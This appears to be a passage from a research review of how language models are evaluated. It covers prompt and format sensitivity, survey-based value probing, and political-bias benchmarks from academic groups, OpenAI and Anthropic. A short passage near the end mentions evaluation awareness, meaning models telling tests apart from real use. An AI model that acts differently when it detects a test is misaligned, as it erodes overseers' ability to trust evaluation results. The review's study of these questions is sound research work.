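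Choosing the best prompt can also be unreliable. *On the Stability of Prompt Ranking in Large Language Model Evaluation* (Du, Liang and colleagues, 2026) compared 20 prompts on random subsets of two benchmarks. With 200 MMLU questions per subset, the prompt rankings for a Qwen model had an average correlation of 0.86 between subsets, but two subsets agreed on the best prompt only 10% of the time. The top prompts had similar scores, so small changes in the sample reordered them. For the same reason, choosing the wrong one usually lowers the score only slightly.

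Du and colleagues suggest penalising prompts with variable results by choosing the one with the highest value of

average score − *z* × *s* / √*K*,

where *s* is the standard deviation of the prompt's scores over *K* subsets and *z* sets the size of the penalty. In their 18 combinations of model, task and subset size, this rule did better than choosing the highest average in 6, worse in 4 and the same in 8, so the benefit is small at best. For someone who wants only the best setting, Zhou, Belardi and colleagues (2025), in *On Speeding Up Language Model Evaluation*, describe an adaptive search that uses the results so far to decide what to run next.

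### An index of sensitivity

A model's accuracy can stay the same while its responses change, for example from one wrong answer to another. Chatterjee, Renduchintala and colleagues (2024), in *POSIX*, therefore measured sensitivity without using the correct answers. Take *N* prompts with the same intent, *x*₁ to *x*_N, and the responses *y*₁ to *y*_N that a model gives to them. Their index for this set is

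ψ = 1 / (*N*(*N* − 1)) × Σᵢ Σⱼ (1 / *L*ⱼ) × |log P(*y*ⱼ | *x*ᵢ) − log P(*y*ⱼ | *x*ⱼ)|,

where *L*ⱼ is the number of tokens in response *y*ⱼ. Each term compares how probable a response is under its own prompt and under another one. If a 10-token reply has a log-probability of −5 under its own prompt and −8 under a paraphrase, that pair contributes 3 / 10, or 0.3. POSIX is the average of ψ over a whole dataset, and it is zero if every response is equally probable under every version of its prompt.

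The table shows the range of values for eight small open models on MMLU and on Alpaca, a set of open-ended requests.

| Change to the prompt | MMLU (multiple choice) | Alpaca (open-ended) |
|---|---|---|
| Spelling errors | 0.07–0.53 | 0.12–0.65 |
| Template | 0.81–1.67 | 0.12–0.37 |
| Paraphrase | 0.11–0.83 | 0.24–0.66 |

On multiple-choice questions, changing the template had the largest effect for all eight models. On open-ended requests, paraphrasing had the largest effect for six of the eight. Free-form answers are therefore also sensitive to prompts, but more to wording than to layout.

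The template values on MMLU may be high partly because the answers are short. If one template leads a model to write "B" and another "(B)", the probability of each response changes a lot even though the choice is the same, and the response has few other tokens to dilute the difference. POSIX measures only consistency, so a model that gives the same wrong answer every time can have an excellent value.

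### What the average converges to

All of these methods describe how results vary within a pool of prompts. If every prompt in the pool uses the same question format, the score under prompt *i* has three parts:

scoreᵢ = *B* + *F* + *p*ᵢ.

*B* is the behaviour in use that the evaluator wants to know about. *F* is the format effect, which all the prompts in that format share. The last part, *p*ᵢ, is the additional effect of the particular prompt, which averages to zero over all possible prompts in the format. If the evaluator draws *n* independent prompts, and these effects have a standard deviation of σ, then

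average score = *B* + *F* + (*p*₁ + … + *p*ₙ) / *n*,

and the last term has a variance of σ² / *n*. More prompts shrink that term towards zero, but *F* does not depend on *n*.

Suppose a model answers 50% of real users' questions correctly, the test format adds 20 points to its score, and prompt effects have a standard deviation of 10 points. With 100 prompts, the standard error of the average is 10 / √100, or 1 point. The average will almost always be between 68% and 72%, about 20 points too high. The typical (root-mean-square) error is √(20² + 10²), or 22.4 points, with one prompt and √(20² + 1²), or 20.0 points, with 100, so the extra 99 runs reduce the error by only about a tenth.

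Averaging over more prompts also makes the result look much more certain. An evaluator who knew about the effect of prompts but not the effect of the format would put an interval of about ±20 points around a single score, which would include the true 50% about half the time. The interval around the average of 100 prompts would be only ±2 points and would almost never include the true value.

The calculation is generous to averaging because it assumes independent prompts. Paraphrases that one model writes from one original instruction probably resemble each other. If the effects of any two prompts have a correlation of *r*, the variance of the average is

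σ² × (*r* + (1 − *r*) / *n*).

With *r* = 0.2, the standard error for 100 prompts is 4.6 points instead of 1, and adding more paraphrases cannot bring it below 4.5.

The 20 points above are only an illustration, and the size of a real format effect has to be measured. But format effects do persist across repeated prompts. In Röttger and colleagues' experiments, the majority answer over ten prompts still reversed between formats on 19 propositions for GPT-3.5 and 23 for Mistral.

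### The same questions in four formats

*Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, June 2026) reports a large test of whether knowledge carries over between formats. The researchers took questions from six multiple-choice benchmarks and kept the 11,842 that at least three of four language models judged suitable for rewriting. Language models then rewrote each question in four formats (multiple choice, true or false, fill in the blank and open question), with three paraphrases in each.

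A model counts as solving a question in a given format if it gets at least two of the three paraphrases right, so the scores already include a little averaging over prompts. Pass@4 is the share of questions that the model solves in at least one format, and pass^4 is the share it solves in all four. The study's measure of robustness is the ratio of pass^4 to pass@4.

Liu and colleagues also tested whether training could make a model more consistent. The table shows the results for GLM4-9B, an open model with 9 billion parameters. Each figure is a percentage of the test questions, none of which were in the training data.

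| Training | Multiple choice | True/false | Fill in the blank | Open | Pass@4 | Pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.7 | 62.6 | 24.8 | 26.6 | 76.7 | 12.1 |
| All questions in four formats | 52.7 | 77.5 | 32.5 | 34.2 | 92.2 | 19.6 |
| Random 30% in four formats | 51.6 | 73.9 | 28.0 | 30.7 | 90.4 | 17.0 |
| Least consistent 30% in four formats | 51.1 | 73.9 | 28.4 | 30.7 | 90.2 | 17.8 |
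| Multiple choice only | 53.2 | 63.5 | 22.6 | 26.6 | 81.6 | 12.1 |

Before training, the model scored 21 points higher on multiple choice than on open questions. Guessing explains a large part of this gap. Suppose the model knew only the 26.6% of answers it got right in the open format and guessed the rest from four options. It would score 45.0% if it made the same guess for all three paraphrases and 38.1% if it guessed afresh each time. Other causes would then account for 3 to 10 points of the gap, or somewhat more, because some source benchmarks have up to ten options. On true-or-false questions, the same assumption gives 63.3%, slightly above the actual score. But guessing is still a format effect for anyone who uses the raw score to predict answers to open questions, and averaging over paraphrases does not remove it.

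Guessing also inflates pass@4. A model that knew nothing would solve about 60% of the questions in at least one of the two formats that list answers. The ratio of 12.1 to 76.7, about 16%, therefore makes the model look less consistent than it is on questions it can answer without guessing. Some rewrites were also faulty, which makes it harder to solve a question in all four formats. Human annotators found that 91.7% of sampled rewrites kept the original answer and 90.7% contained all the necessary context.

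Putting all the training questions into four formats raised pass^4 by more than half, but it took four times as many training examples as using the same questions only as multiple choice. The two 30% versions allow a fairer comparison because they used as many examples as the multiple-choice training in the last row. They raised pass^4 by 40% and 47%, while the multiple-choice training left it unchanged. The gains from training on all four formats were much smaller on BIG-Bench Hard, a separate set of difficult tasks, where accuracy on open questions rose from 23.4% to 24.6%. Size mattered more than training, since a 32-billion-parameter model from the same family had a pass^4 of 26.0% without this training, higher than any version of the smaller model.

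*EduArt* (2026), an art history benchmark, reports larger gaps. Models that scored above 94% on multiple choice could fall below 25% when they had to complete a text without options. Some of this gap may come from differences in difficulty, because the formats do not all use the same questions.

### Where the argument fails or weakens

The argument does not apply if the real task has the same fixed format as the test. Suppose a company uses a language model to sort customer emails into five categories. Its software puts every email into the same template, and the model replies with one label. A test in that format has no format effect, because the company uses the same format. An average over paraphrases would be the wrong summary, since the company will use only one prompt. It should choose the prompt that works best and, as Mizrahi and colleagues advise, confirm the result on new examples.

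The argument also weakens if the pool includes realistic free-form prompts. If half of the prompts have a format effect of 20 points and the other half have none, the average is off by 10 points. The remaining error depends on an arbitrary mix, so reporting each format separately would be more informative. An evaluator could instead draw formats at random from those that people use. The error from format would then shrink as the number of formats grows, but adding prompts in the same formats would not reduce it. If format effects vary with a standard deviation of 20 points, four formats leave a standard error from format of 20 / √4, or 10 points, whether the evaluator runs 100 prompts or 10,000.

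Fixed tests are more useful for comparisons because a shared format effect can cancel out. For models 1 and 2, the expected difference in average scores is

(*B*₁ − *B*₂) + (*F*₁ − *F*₂).

If the format raises both models' scores equally, the second bracket is zero and the comparison is correct even though both scores are too high. Averaging over prompts is useful here because it removes variation that could reverse their order. But formats rarely help all models equally. In Suzgun and colleagues' test of news chatbots, answer options added 22 points to GPT-4o-mini's score and 11 to Gemini 3 Pro's. Multiple choice ranked the two correctly but understated the gap between them by 11 points.

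The same reasoning applies to tracking one model over time. A sudden change in the result of a stable test is good evidence that the model has changed, but weaker evidence of what has changed, because training can alter the format effect itself. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, training only on multiple choice raised GLM4-9B's multiple-choice score by 5.5 points but did not change its score on open questions. Someone tracking the model with a multiple-choice test, even one carefully averaged over prompts, would have reported an improvement that users asking open questions would not have noticed.

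### Making survey-based tests more robust

Evaluators usually can't check answers to questions about values against a key, so they often treat stability as the main sign of quality. In *Revisiting LLM Value Probing Strategies*, Shen, Singh and colleagues (2025) asked whether value tests are also expressive, meaning their results carry information about the model. They point out that a method that always assigned equal probability to every option would be perfectly robust but meaningless.

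One study tested open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters on 206 questions from the World Values Survey, an international opinion survey. It read the answers from the probability of each option's letter, from the probability of the option's full text, and from written replies. Reversing the order of the options or relabelling them changed the answers considerably, even after averaging over three prompt styles. Averaging over one feature of the prompt therefore doesn't remove the effects of other features. Larger models gave steadier answers with all three methods.

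Scoring the full text of the options was the most stable method overall, but some of that stability may be the kind that Shen and colleagues warn about. The method in effect averages over an option's tokens, most of which are easy to predict once the letter is given. This pulls the options' probabilities closer together, which leaves them less room to change when the prompt changes. Suppose a model gives the letter A a probability of 0.8 and B 0.1, and each option has two more tokens with a probability of 0.9. Considering only these two options, A gets 89% of the total when only the letters are scored and 67% when the full text is.

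To test expressiveness, Shen and colleagues used GPT-4 Turbo to write short scenarios, each with two actions that reflected opposite values. In one, a spouse suggests moving their elderly parents into the couple's home. The models rated each action, and the researchers compared the ratings with the survey answers, averaged over all the prompt variations. The correlations were mostly between 0.1 and 0.3, so the two kinds of self-report agreed only weakly even after averaging. This was not a direct test of behaviour, because rating an action is still a form of self-report.

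Libovický (2026), in *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, gives more practical advice for researchers who compare models with human populations. He asked four small open models 143 questions from the same survey and recommends three changes:

- Let the model explain its reasoning before it gives a number.
- Sample at least 100 answers per question at ordinary settings, instead of taking only the most probable one.
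- Use several measures of similarity, including one that looks at how answers to different questions go together.

The choice of sampling method could reverse a conclusion. When a Mistral model explained its reasoning, its average squared difference from American respondents, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.188 with the most probable answers and 0.022 with sampled ones. For comparison, the figure was 0.009 between the United States and the United Kingdom and 0.069 between Germany and Iran. The recommendation to have models explain their reasoning has weaker support than the recommendation to sample answers. With sampled answers, reasoning brought three of the models closer to American respondents but increased EuroLLM's difference from 0.059 to 0.125.

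The third recommendation addresses a problem that averages conceal. A model can match people's average answers without matching how their opinions are related. For example, people who want religion to play a larger role in society may be more likely to say that mothers of young children should stay at home. Libovický calculated the correlation between answers to every pair of questions, both across people in the survey and across repeated conversations with a model. He calls the distance between the two sets of correlations the self-correlation distance. Between countries it ranged from 0.64 to 0.95. The Mistral setup that best matched Americans' average answers had a distance of 1.62, because its answers to different questions were much more strongly correlated than people's.

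These changes make survey results more repeatable and more informative about how a model answers surveys. Libovický suggests that having the model reason before answering is also closer to ordinary chatbot use, but the model still ends with a number on a scale, which few users ask for. He acknowledges that a model might support a value when asked about it directly and still write texts that reflect different values.

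## How free-form evaluations are built and how realistic they are

An evaluator has to read what a model writes to find out whether it favours one value in a survey and another in its writing. A questionnaire can't supply the prompts for this, so the evaluator must choose another source. *IssueBench* (Röttger, Hinck and colleagues, 2025) takes its prompts from chat logs to measure issue bias, a model's tendency to take the same position on an issue whenever it writes about it.

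### From chat logs to test prompts

The researchers began with the opening messages of 1.77 million conversations in five public datasets, including WildChat, LMSYS-Chat-1M and ShareGPT. Simple filters removed non-English messages, very short or long ones, and those on subjects such as programming. GPT-4 then picked out 32,134 messages that touched on a political issue, which the researchers defined broadly as any matter of public debate. Its labels matched human labels on 94.7% of 1,000 sampled messages.

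A program grouped messages with similar meanings into 396 clusters. The researchers removed clusters of spam, very toxic text, forecasts and messages that shared only a format, then wrote one issue for each of the remaining 212. The issues range from "the Yugoslav Wars" to "the regulation of cryptocurrency". For 25 of them, such as domestic violence and white supremacy, most people would want a model to be consistently negative. Each issue has three framings, for example "capitalism", "capitalism being good" and "capitalism being bad".

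The templates came from about 8,700 of the same messages, which GPT-4 had identified as requests for a piece of writing. Four graduate students replaced the issue in each message with a placeholder and deleted any words that expressed a view, but kept the user's spelling and punctuation. A request for a positive "poeem" about Donald Trump's indictment became "write me a poeem about", followed by the placeholder. This produced 3,916 distinct templates, and combining everything gives

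3,916 templates × 212 issues × 3 framings = 2,490,576 prompts.

IssueBench combines real templates with real issues, but most of the combinations are artificial. One template asks for "a very bad and chaotic rap", and the full set pairs it with every issue, including the Holocaust. Every issue also has equal weight, although the original clusters ranged from 15 messages to 540. Only about a quarter of the political messages in the logs asked for a piece of writing, so IssueBench leaves out most of what these users wanted when they raised a political subject.

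An LLM judge labels each response on a five-point scale, from 1 if it presents only the favourable side of the issue to 5 if it presents only the unfavourable side. A 2 or a 4 means the response mostly takes one side but mentions the other, and a 3 means it is neutral or ambivalent. Refusals have their own label. To choose a judge, the researchers tried 13 models with eight versions of the instructions on 500 responses that two of them had labelled by hand. Llama 3.1 70B did best, with an F1 of 0.77 averaged over the labels, or 0.88 if "only" and "mostly" count as the same answer. It almost never labelled a favourable text as unfavourable.

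The same judge scored anywhere from 0.62 to 0.77 depending on the version of the instructions. The 0.77 is probably a little too high, because the researchers picked the best of 104 combinations using the same 500 responses.

### What models write by default

Röttger and colleagues tested eight models that were current in November 2024, using 1,000 of the templates and five responses per prompt. They counted a model as having a consistent stance on an issue if at least half of its responses had the same label. The table shows how many issues had each majority label for GPT-4o-mini.

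| Framing | Only favourable | Mostly favourable | Neutral | Mostly unfavourable | Only unfavourable | Refusal | No majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 12 | 55 | 69 | 20 | 24 | 0 | 32 |
| Positive | 90 | 77 | 6 | 1 | 0 | 5 | 33 |
| Negative | 0 | 0 | 0 | 86 | 111 | 0 | 15 |

With neutral framing, the model took a consistent side on 111 of the 212 issues. It stayed neutral on some of the most disputed ones, such as the ethics of abortion, but consistently wrote in favour of gender-inclusive language and reducing carbon emissions. When a prompt specified a side, the model usually complied, often with a brief mention of the other side. But the more often GPT-4o-mini wrote purely favourable texts about an issue under neutral framing, the less often it wrote purely unfavourable ones on request (a correlation of −0.65 across issues).

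Agreement across 1,000 templates is much stronger evidence than agreement across ten, but each issue is described by the same phrase in all of them, so any slant in that phrase does not average out. GPT-4o-mini was most favourable on issues including "helping the homeless" and "environmental sustainability", which are goals that few people would write an essay against. Naming a disputed policy instead, such as a tax to pay for shelters, might have produced a more mixed result.

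The eight models behaved almost identically. The difference between their label distributions, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (completely different), averaged 0.02 for the least similar pair. The clearest exceptions were two issues about Chinese politics, on which the largest Qwen model, developed in China, was less critical than the others.

For 20 issues, the researchers also compared the models with American voters who had answered questions on iSideWith, a website where people volunteer their views. The models were closer to Democratic than Republican voters on 17 of these issues and more extreme than either party on 10. On the death penalty, for example, Democrats were almost evenly split (−0.04 on a scale from −1 to 1), while the models scored between −0.51 and −0.47. The finding about extremeness should be treated with caution because it compares repeated answers from one model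 with single answers from many people. A voter who mildly supports a policy would vote yes every time if asked repeatedly, and so score +1. The direction of the lean is more informative than its size, but it is based on only the 20 issues that happened to appear in both sources.

### How OpenAI and Anthropic test their own models

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test with about 500 questions on 100 topics. Each topic has five versions, written from a charged liberal, mildly liberal, neutral, mildly conservative and charged conservative point of view. The judge, GPT-5 thinking, gives each reply a score from 0 to 1, where 1 is very biased. It looks for five faults:

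- dismissing the user's viewpoint
- amplifying the user's slant
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering only one side when the user did not ask for that
- refusing to answer without a good reason.

OpenAI found little bias on neutral or mildly slanted questions and moderate bias on charged ones. Charged liberal questions had the largest effect. Its GPT-5 models had bias scores about 30% lower than their predecessors, whose worst-case scores were 0.107 for GPT-4o and 0.138 for o3. Even the answers that OpenAI wrote as examples of objectivity did not score zero. One of the tested models was also the judge, which weakens the comparison between generations.

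The five versions of a question differ in more than slant. In one set, the neutral version is "Are young moms happy?", while the mildly conservative one is about why the media oppose young motherhood and what women should do. A difference in bias between the two could come from the subject as well as the slant.

OpenAI also applied the same method to a sample of real ChatGPT traffic and estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all responses showed signs of political bias. Evaluations are rarely checked against actual use like this, though outsiders cannot repeat the check. The figure is low partly because most conversations have nothing to do with politics. In the logs behind IssueBench, roughly 2% of opening messages passed the political filter. If ChatGPT's share were similar, OpenAI's estimate would mean that fewer than 0.5% of political responses showed signs of bias.

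Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) instead uses 1,350 pairs of prompts, covering 150 topics and nine kinds of task, from persuasive essays to jokes. Both prompts in a pair ask for the same kind of help on the same topic, but from opposing sides, such as an argument for Democratic healthcare policy and one for Republican. The judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, decides whether the two replies are equally helpful and well argued, whether they acknowledge opposing views, and whether the model refused.

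Gemini 2.5 Pro was even-handed on 97% of pairs, Grok 4 on 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 on 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 94%, GPT-5 on 89% and Llama 4 on 66%. Anthropic gave its own models a system prompt (instructions that precede every conversation) that asked for balance on political topics, but gave GPT-5 and Gemini none. It acknowledges that such instructions can noticeably change the result.

The results also depended on which model graded the replies. When GPT-5 graded a sample of 250 prompts, it agreed with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on even-handedness 92% of the time. If both accepted about 90% of the pairs, roughly the average in the main results, they would agree 82% of the time by chance, since 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. Cohen's κ would then be (0.92 − 0.82) / 0.18, or about 0.56, only moderate agreement. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that the largest gap between the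 two judges was on Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes accepted pairs that Claude rejected, in which one reply was polite but did not do what the user had asked. Llama 4's low score therefore depends partly on whether giving one side such a reply counts as unequal treatment.

Anthropic has kept using the test. *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) reports scores of 95% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 96% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, and in July Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5 performed about as well as Opus 4.8 on its tests of bias and integrity. Because so many models score near the top of the scale, the test can still detect when a model gets much worse, but it is of little use for ranking the good ones.

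The paired test and IssueBench can also give conflicting results for the same model without either being wrong. A model that writes equally strong essays for both sides passes Anthropic's test, even if it favours one side whenever the user expresses no preference. Anthropic's prompts all come from one side or the other, so the test does not measure that default.

### Longer conversations

These tests grade one reply at a time, whereas people often argue with a chatbot over several turns. *PoliticsBench* (Khetan and Khetan, 2026) placed eight models in 20 role-played situations that develop over four stages. In one, a city installs AI cameras to stop muggings. A privacy group then asks the model's character to sue. Next, crime drops, but the character gets a warning for a minor offence. Finally, the system falsely flags the character as a suspect. At each stage, the model writes its private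 thoughts and then its reply. It later answers questions about what is "non-negotiable" and what the character has sacrificed. After the role-play, the model reflects on its answers.

Three LLM judges rated each stage from 0 to 20 on ten traits, five that the researchers classified as left-leaning and five as right-leaning. The overall score is

score = sum over traits of weight × (rating − 10),

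where the weights are positive for left-leaning traits and negative for right-leaning ones. The result runs from −100 to 100. Seven models came out clearly left of zero, and Grok 4.1 came out to the right, though the paper gives three different figures for it, from −7.8 to −22.7.

The choice of traits affects these scores. "Nuanced pragmatism" counts as left-leaning with a weight of 0.875, and "moral certainty" counts as right-leaning with a weight of −1. Suppose a careful, balanced reply gets 18 for nuance, 6 for certainty and 10 for everything else. Its score is 0.875 × 8 + 1 × 4 = 11, which is left of centre, although the reply took no side. A deliberately balanced reply that the researchers gave the judges scored 15.5 on average. Certainty also accounts for about 8 of the 18 points that put Grok on the right in the table of traits. Much of what the benchmark records as political lean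 could therefore be a difference in tone.

The longer format drew out firmer positions. On a scale from 0 to 5, commitment to a stance averaged 3.08 when the researchers asked for an opinion directly and 4.47 during the interaction, peaking at 4.75 in the stage that asks for non-negotiables. But asking for non-negotiables practically requires a firm position, so it constrains the answer even though the model writes freely, much like the instructions to take a side in the Political Compass experiments. The ratings also became more sensitive to paraphrasing in the later stages. Khetan and Khetan acknowledge that they can't fully separate the model's own tendencies from those of the character it plays. The design is a reasonable test of political role-play, but its relevance to someone asking for facts about surveillance is uncertain.

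### Real, templated and generated prompts

Many of these results depend on how the evaluator writes the prompts, so it would help to know which way of writing them is closest to real use. Chalkidis (2026), in *Templated or fully synthetic?*, compared three kinds of prompt on six topics: climate change, immigration, AI adoption, and the Israel-Palestine, Russia-Ukraine and US/Israel-Iran conflicts. The prompts asked for information, an opinion or a piece of writing, and the user was neutral or on one of two sides.

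- **Real prompts** came from the political messages in WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M that the IssueBench team had released.
- **Templated prompts** combined 50 templates for each type of request with a phrase for each topic and stance. The writing templates came from IssueBench, and Chalkidis made the others from real messages.
- **Generated prompts** were the work of Claude Opus 4.8, which received a description of each debate and 20 real examples. The instructions told it to express a user's stance mainly through assumptions, selective facts or appeals to partisan sources, and not just through loaded words.

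The templated and generated sets had 2,700 prompts each. Three people and three language models then ranked the prompts in 120 groups of three, one of each kind, by how likely a real person was to have typed them. Ties were allowed.

| Prompts | People: ranked first | People: mean rank | Models: ranked first | Models: mean rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 39.2% | 1.25 | 39.5% | 1.71 |
| Generated | 36.1% | 1.26 | 45.0% | 1.56 |
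| Templated | 24.7% | 1.53 | 15.5% | 2.26 |

People found the generated prompts about as realistic as the real ones and more realistic than the templated ones. The models also found the templated prompts less realistic, by a much wider margin. The models agreed with one another far more than people did. Kendall's *W*, which is 1 when all rankings match, was 0.65 for the models and 0.21 for the people.

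The human result is weaker evidence than the averages suggest. All three people were researchers working on AI-related topics, and 83% of their rankings contained a tie, including 37% in which all three prompts tied. One of them noticed the repeated phrases in the templates but decided not to penalize the templates for them.

The guidelines may also have favoured the generated prompts. They listed casual language, informal spelling and missing context as possible signs of a real user, and Chalkidis had told Claude to write in a casual, blunt and rambling style with informal grammar. The ranking therefore partly measures how well Claude followed its instructions, which could explain why the language models ranked generated opinion requests first 58.6% of the time and real ones only 25.7%.

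A separate test checked whether readers could identify each prompt's intended topic, request and stance. For stance, people's labels matched the intended ones best on generated prompts (κ = 0.97), followed by real ones (0.84) and templated ones (0.69). Some generated prompts did not name their topic, such as one that asked about media coverage of "the war". Chalkidis had Claude repair these before the main experiment, and replaced the most suggestive phrases in the templates.

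### How a topic phrase takes a side

Chalkidis then gave the templated and generated prompts to GPT 5.4 mini and Grok 4.3, two widely used models from the spring of 2026. Three LLM judges rated each reply on a five-point scale from one side of the debate to the other, and a majority vote determined the label. The lean in each setting is the average label minus 3, so it ranges from −2 to 2, with 0 as neutral.

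When the user was neutral, GPT 5.4 mini's replies were on average 0.48 points from neutral with templated prompts and 0.07 with generated ones. For Grok 4.3, the figures were 0.36 and 0.05. Two evaluators testing the same model on the same topics could therefore disagree about whether it leans at all.

Climate change had some of the largest gaps. The table shows GPT 5.4 mini's lean when the user was neutral. Negative numbers mean it leaned towards urgent climate action.

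| Request | Templated | Generated |
|---|---|---|
| Information | −1.63 | −0.39 |
| Opinion | −1.03 | −0.30 |
| Writing | −1.56 | −0.06 |

Chalkidis traces the gap to the phrase that fills the template. The same phrase has to fit grammatically into all 50 templates and work with endings such as "being severe" or "not being severe". For climate change, the neutral phrase was "the climate change and the appropriate policy response", so one template reads "What is your take on the climate change and the appropriate policy response?" This wording presupposes that some policy response is appropriate, which suggests that there is a serious problem. A model that simply answers the question will tend to describe the problem and what governments should do about it, and the judges then record a lean towards urgency. An earlier phrase, which mentioned "the severity of" climate change, pushed the replies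 even further towards urgency.

The same thing happened with "the Russian invasion and action in Ukraine", which many readers take as criticism of Russia. Adding "being justified" was meant to present the user as pro-Russian, but GPT 5.4 mini's replies to these requests for information leaned towards Ukraine by 0.96 points, compared with only 0.10 for generated pro-Russian prompts. When the phrase matched the user's intended stance, templates could exaggerate the lean. Requests for information built on the phrase for opposing the US and Israeli strikes on Iran produced a lean of 1.16 towards Iran, compared with 0.23 for generated prompts.

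Climate change and the war in Ukraine account for 85% of the difference between the methods under neutral framing. On the other four topics, GPT 5.4 mini's replies to neutral templated prompts were only about 0.1 points from neutral on average. A template with a well-chosen phrase can therefore work, but the evaluator has to test the phrase first.

The wording of the phrase may not explain the whole gap, because the two sets of prompts also cover different things. The generated set's examples of neutral requests for information include "What was the Kyoto Protocol?" and a request to explain the Budapest Memorandum, an agreement on Ukraine's security. These narrow factual questions leave little room for a stance, while the templates cover the whole subject. If real users mostly ask narrow questions, the generated set represents ordinary use better, but it is less informative about how the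 model handles broad questions.

A reply that scores near zero isn't necessarily better, either. Chalkidis's description of the urgency side includes the claims that warming is severe and caused by humans, so a reply that states the scientific evidence accurately could count as leaning toward urgency, and one that gives equal space to doubts about that evidence could count as neutral.

### The missing comparison with real prompts

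The experiment shows that the two methods give different results, but it does not show which is closer to real use, because Chalkidis did not collect the models' replies to the real prompts. He gives the good reason that the logs contained too few suitable prompts. There were only 1,313 on the six topics, just four of them about the conflict with Iran, and most combinations of topic, request and stance had fewer than 20.

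But seven of the 54 combinations had more than 50 real prompts, all from neutral users. These include three combinations where the two methods disagreed: requests for information about climate change (104 prompts), requests for information about the war in Ukraine (82) and requests for opinions about that war (86). The constructed sets had 50 prompts for each combination, so a direct comparison with real prompts seems possible for some of the most important results, at least for the kinds of users in these older logs.

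Another possible weakness of templates is that a model may recognise them as a test. Earlier work cited by Chalkidis found that leading models can often tell evaluations from real use, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives evaluation awareness as one reason to be cautious about its own alignment results. The realism rankings show that language models can spot templated political prompts when asked to compare prompts. They do not show that GPT 5.4 mini or Grok 4.3 noticed anything while answering, or that noticing would have changed their replies. The leading phrase alone is enough to explain the climate result.

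### Judges without an answer key

A judge of political stance has no reference answer to grade against, and its own leanings may affect where it places the centre. This can happen even when judges agree closely with one another, as with the balanced reply that scored 15.5 points left of centre in PoliticsBench.

Chalkidis tried to limit the problem by using judges from China, Europe and the United States, none made by the developers of the tested models. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's α (1 is perfect and 0 is chance), was 0.91 on replies to templated prompts and 0.82 on replies to generated ones. It was lowest on the war in Ukraine, at 0.60 and 0.72. The Chinese judge, DeepSeek V4 Pro, differed most from the others, and its labels were slightly more favourable to Russia than the majority's. Using it alone would have changed GPT 5.4 mini's lean by 0.07 points on average and by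 at most 0.32. That is too little to explain a gap of 1.2 points on climate change, but it is as large as the average lean on neutral generated prompts, so small leans measured this way could come from the judge.

The three judges could also share a bias that their agreement would hide. Unlike the IssueBench team, Chalkidis did not compare the judges' labels with human ones. Another option is to have ordinary users rate the replies. Harrison (2025) describes a Stanford study in which both Republicans and Democrats perceived a left-leaning slant in language models' answers on contentious topics. Such ratings measure how the public perceives a reply, which matters for trust, but people with different politics may also disagree about where the political center is. Stanford HAI's *Toward Political Neutrality in AI* (2025) argues that true neutrality is impossible and that developers can only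 approximate it.

The label "neutral" also covers replies that present both sides, decline to take a side, or describe the subject without mentioning the dispute. A lean of 0 for a whole setting could mean that half the replies took one side and half the other. Röttger and colleagues avoided this ambiguity by publishing the distribution of labels.

### The model's stance and the user's request

If a user asks for an essay against immigration and the model writes one, evaluators learn that the model follows instructions, but they learn little about which side it would favour if the user hadn't chosen one. This is a particular problem for tests of writing assistance, where following the user's instructions is the whole task.

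Asking from both sides helps to separate a model's own lean from its tendency to move towards the user's side. Suppose the model has a lean *b* and moves a distance *c* towards whatever side the user takes. Its replies to users on the two sides will then average *b* − *c* and *b* + *c*. The midpoint is *b*, and half the gap is *c*. The table applies this to GPT 5.4 mini's replies to generated prompts about climate change.

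| Request | User favours urgency | User favours moderation | Midpoint (*b*) | Half the gap (*c*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information | −0.78 | −0.02 | −0.40 | 0.38 |
| Opinion | −1.04 | −0.14 | −0.59 | 0.45 |
| Writing | −1.98 | 1.00 | −0.49 | 1.49 |

The model shifted toward the user's side three to four times as much when writing a text as when giving information or an opinion, but its own lean was similar in all three tasks. An evaluator who looked only at the essays written for one side would have mistaken the model's compliance with the request for its own view. Looking only at the neutral writing prompts would also have been misleading, because the lean there was just −0.06.

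This calculation assumes that the prompts for the two sides are equally forceful. Chalkidis asked Claude to match them but did not check that it had. The scale also ends at −2, so the essays for urgency could score almost no lower. And a model may have good reason to treat the sides differently if one of them relies on false claims.

Anthropic's test compares how much a model helps each side, so a model that helps both equally passes, however one-sided each essay is. OpenAI instead tells its judge not to penalise one-sided coverage that the user requested. Both choices are sensible for a company that wants its chatbot to be useful to everyone. Someone worried about large amounts of persuasive text might object to the model writing such essays at all, and neither score would reflect that objection.

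### Comparability and expense

Free-form scores depend on the evaluator's definition of bias, whereas a multiple-choice score means roughly the same thing wherever it appears. GPT-5 did well on OpenAI's test but scored lower on Anthropic's than four of the other five models. These results are compatible because OpenAI's test penalises faults in single replies, while Anthropic's penalises differences between two replies. Even similar tests are hard to compare. Chalkidis used the IssueBench scale but counted a reply as mostly one-sided at about 75% instead of 90%, so his study classes some replies as leaning that IssueBench would call neutral. Anthropic also warns that every run produces new replies, so its scores may vary by more than the published error margins.

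Free-form tests also take more computing. With 636,000 prompts, five responses to each and eight models, the IssueBench experiments produced 25.4 million texts, all of which the judge had to label. Much of this was probably unnecessary for the main findings. If about half of a model's responses on an issue receive a certain label, 100 templates measure that share with a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 100), or 5 percentage points, which is precise enough to identify any clear majority. One response to each of 100 templates would have required about 509,000 texts, a fiftieth of the actual number. OpenAI's test needs only about 500 replies per model, and Anthropic's needs 2,700.

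The larger burden is human work that an evaluator cannot easily skip. People have to check that prompts resemble real requests, that topic phrases are neutral and that the judge's labels match human readings of the responses. IssueBench validated its judge against 500 hand-labelled responses, but this check covered only one scale, one type of request and models from 2024. A new type of request or newer, more evasive models would require another check.
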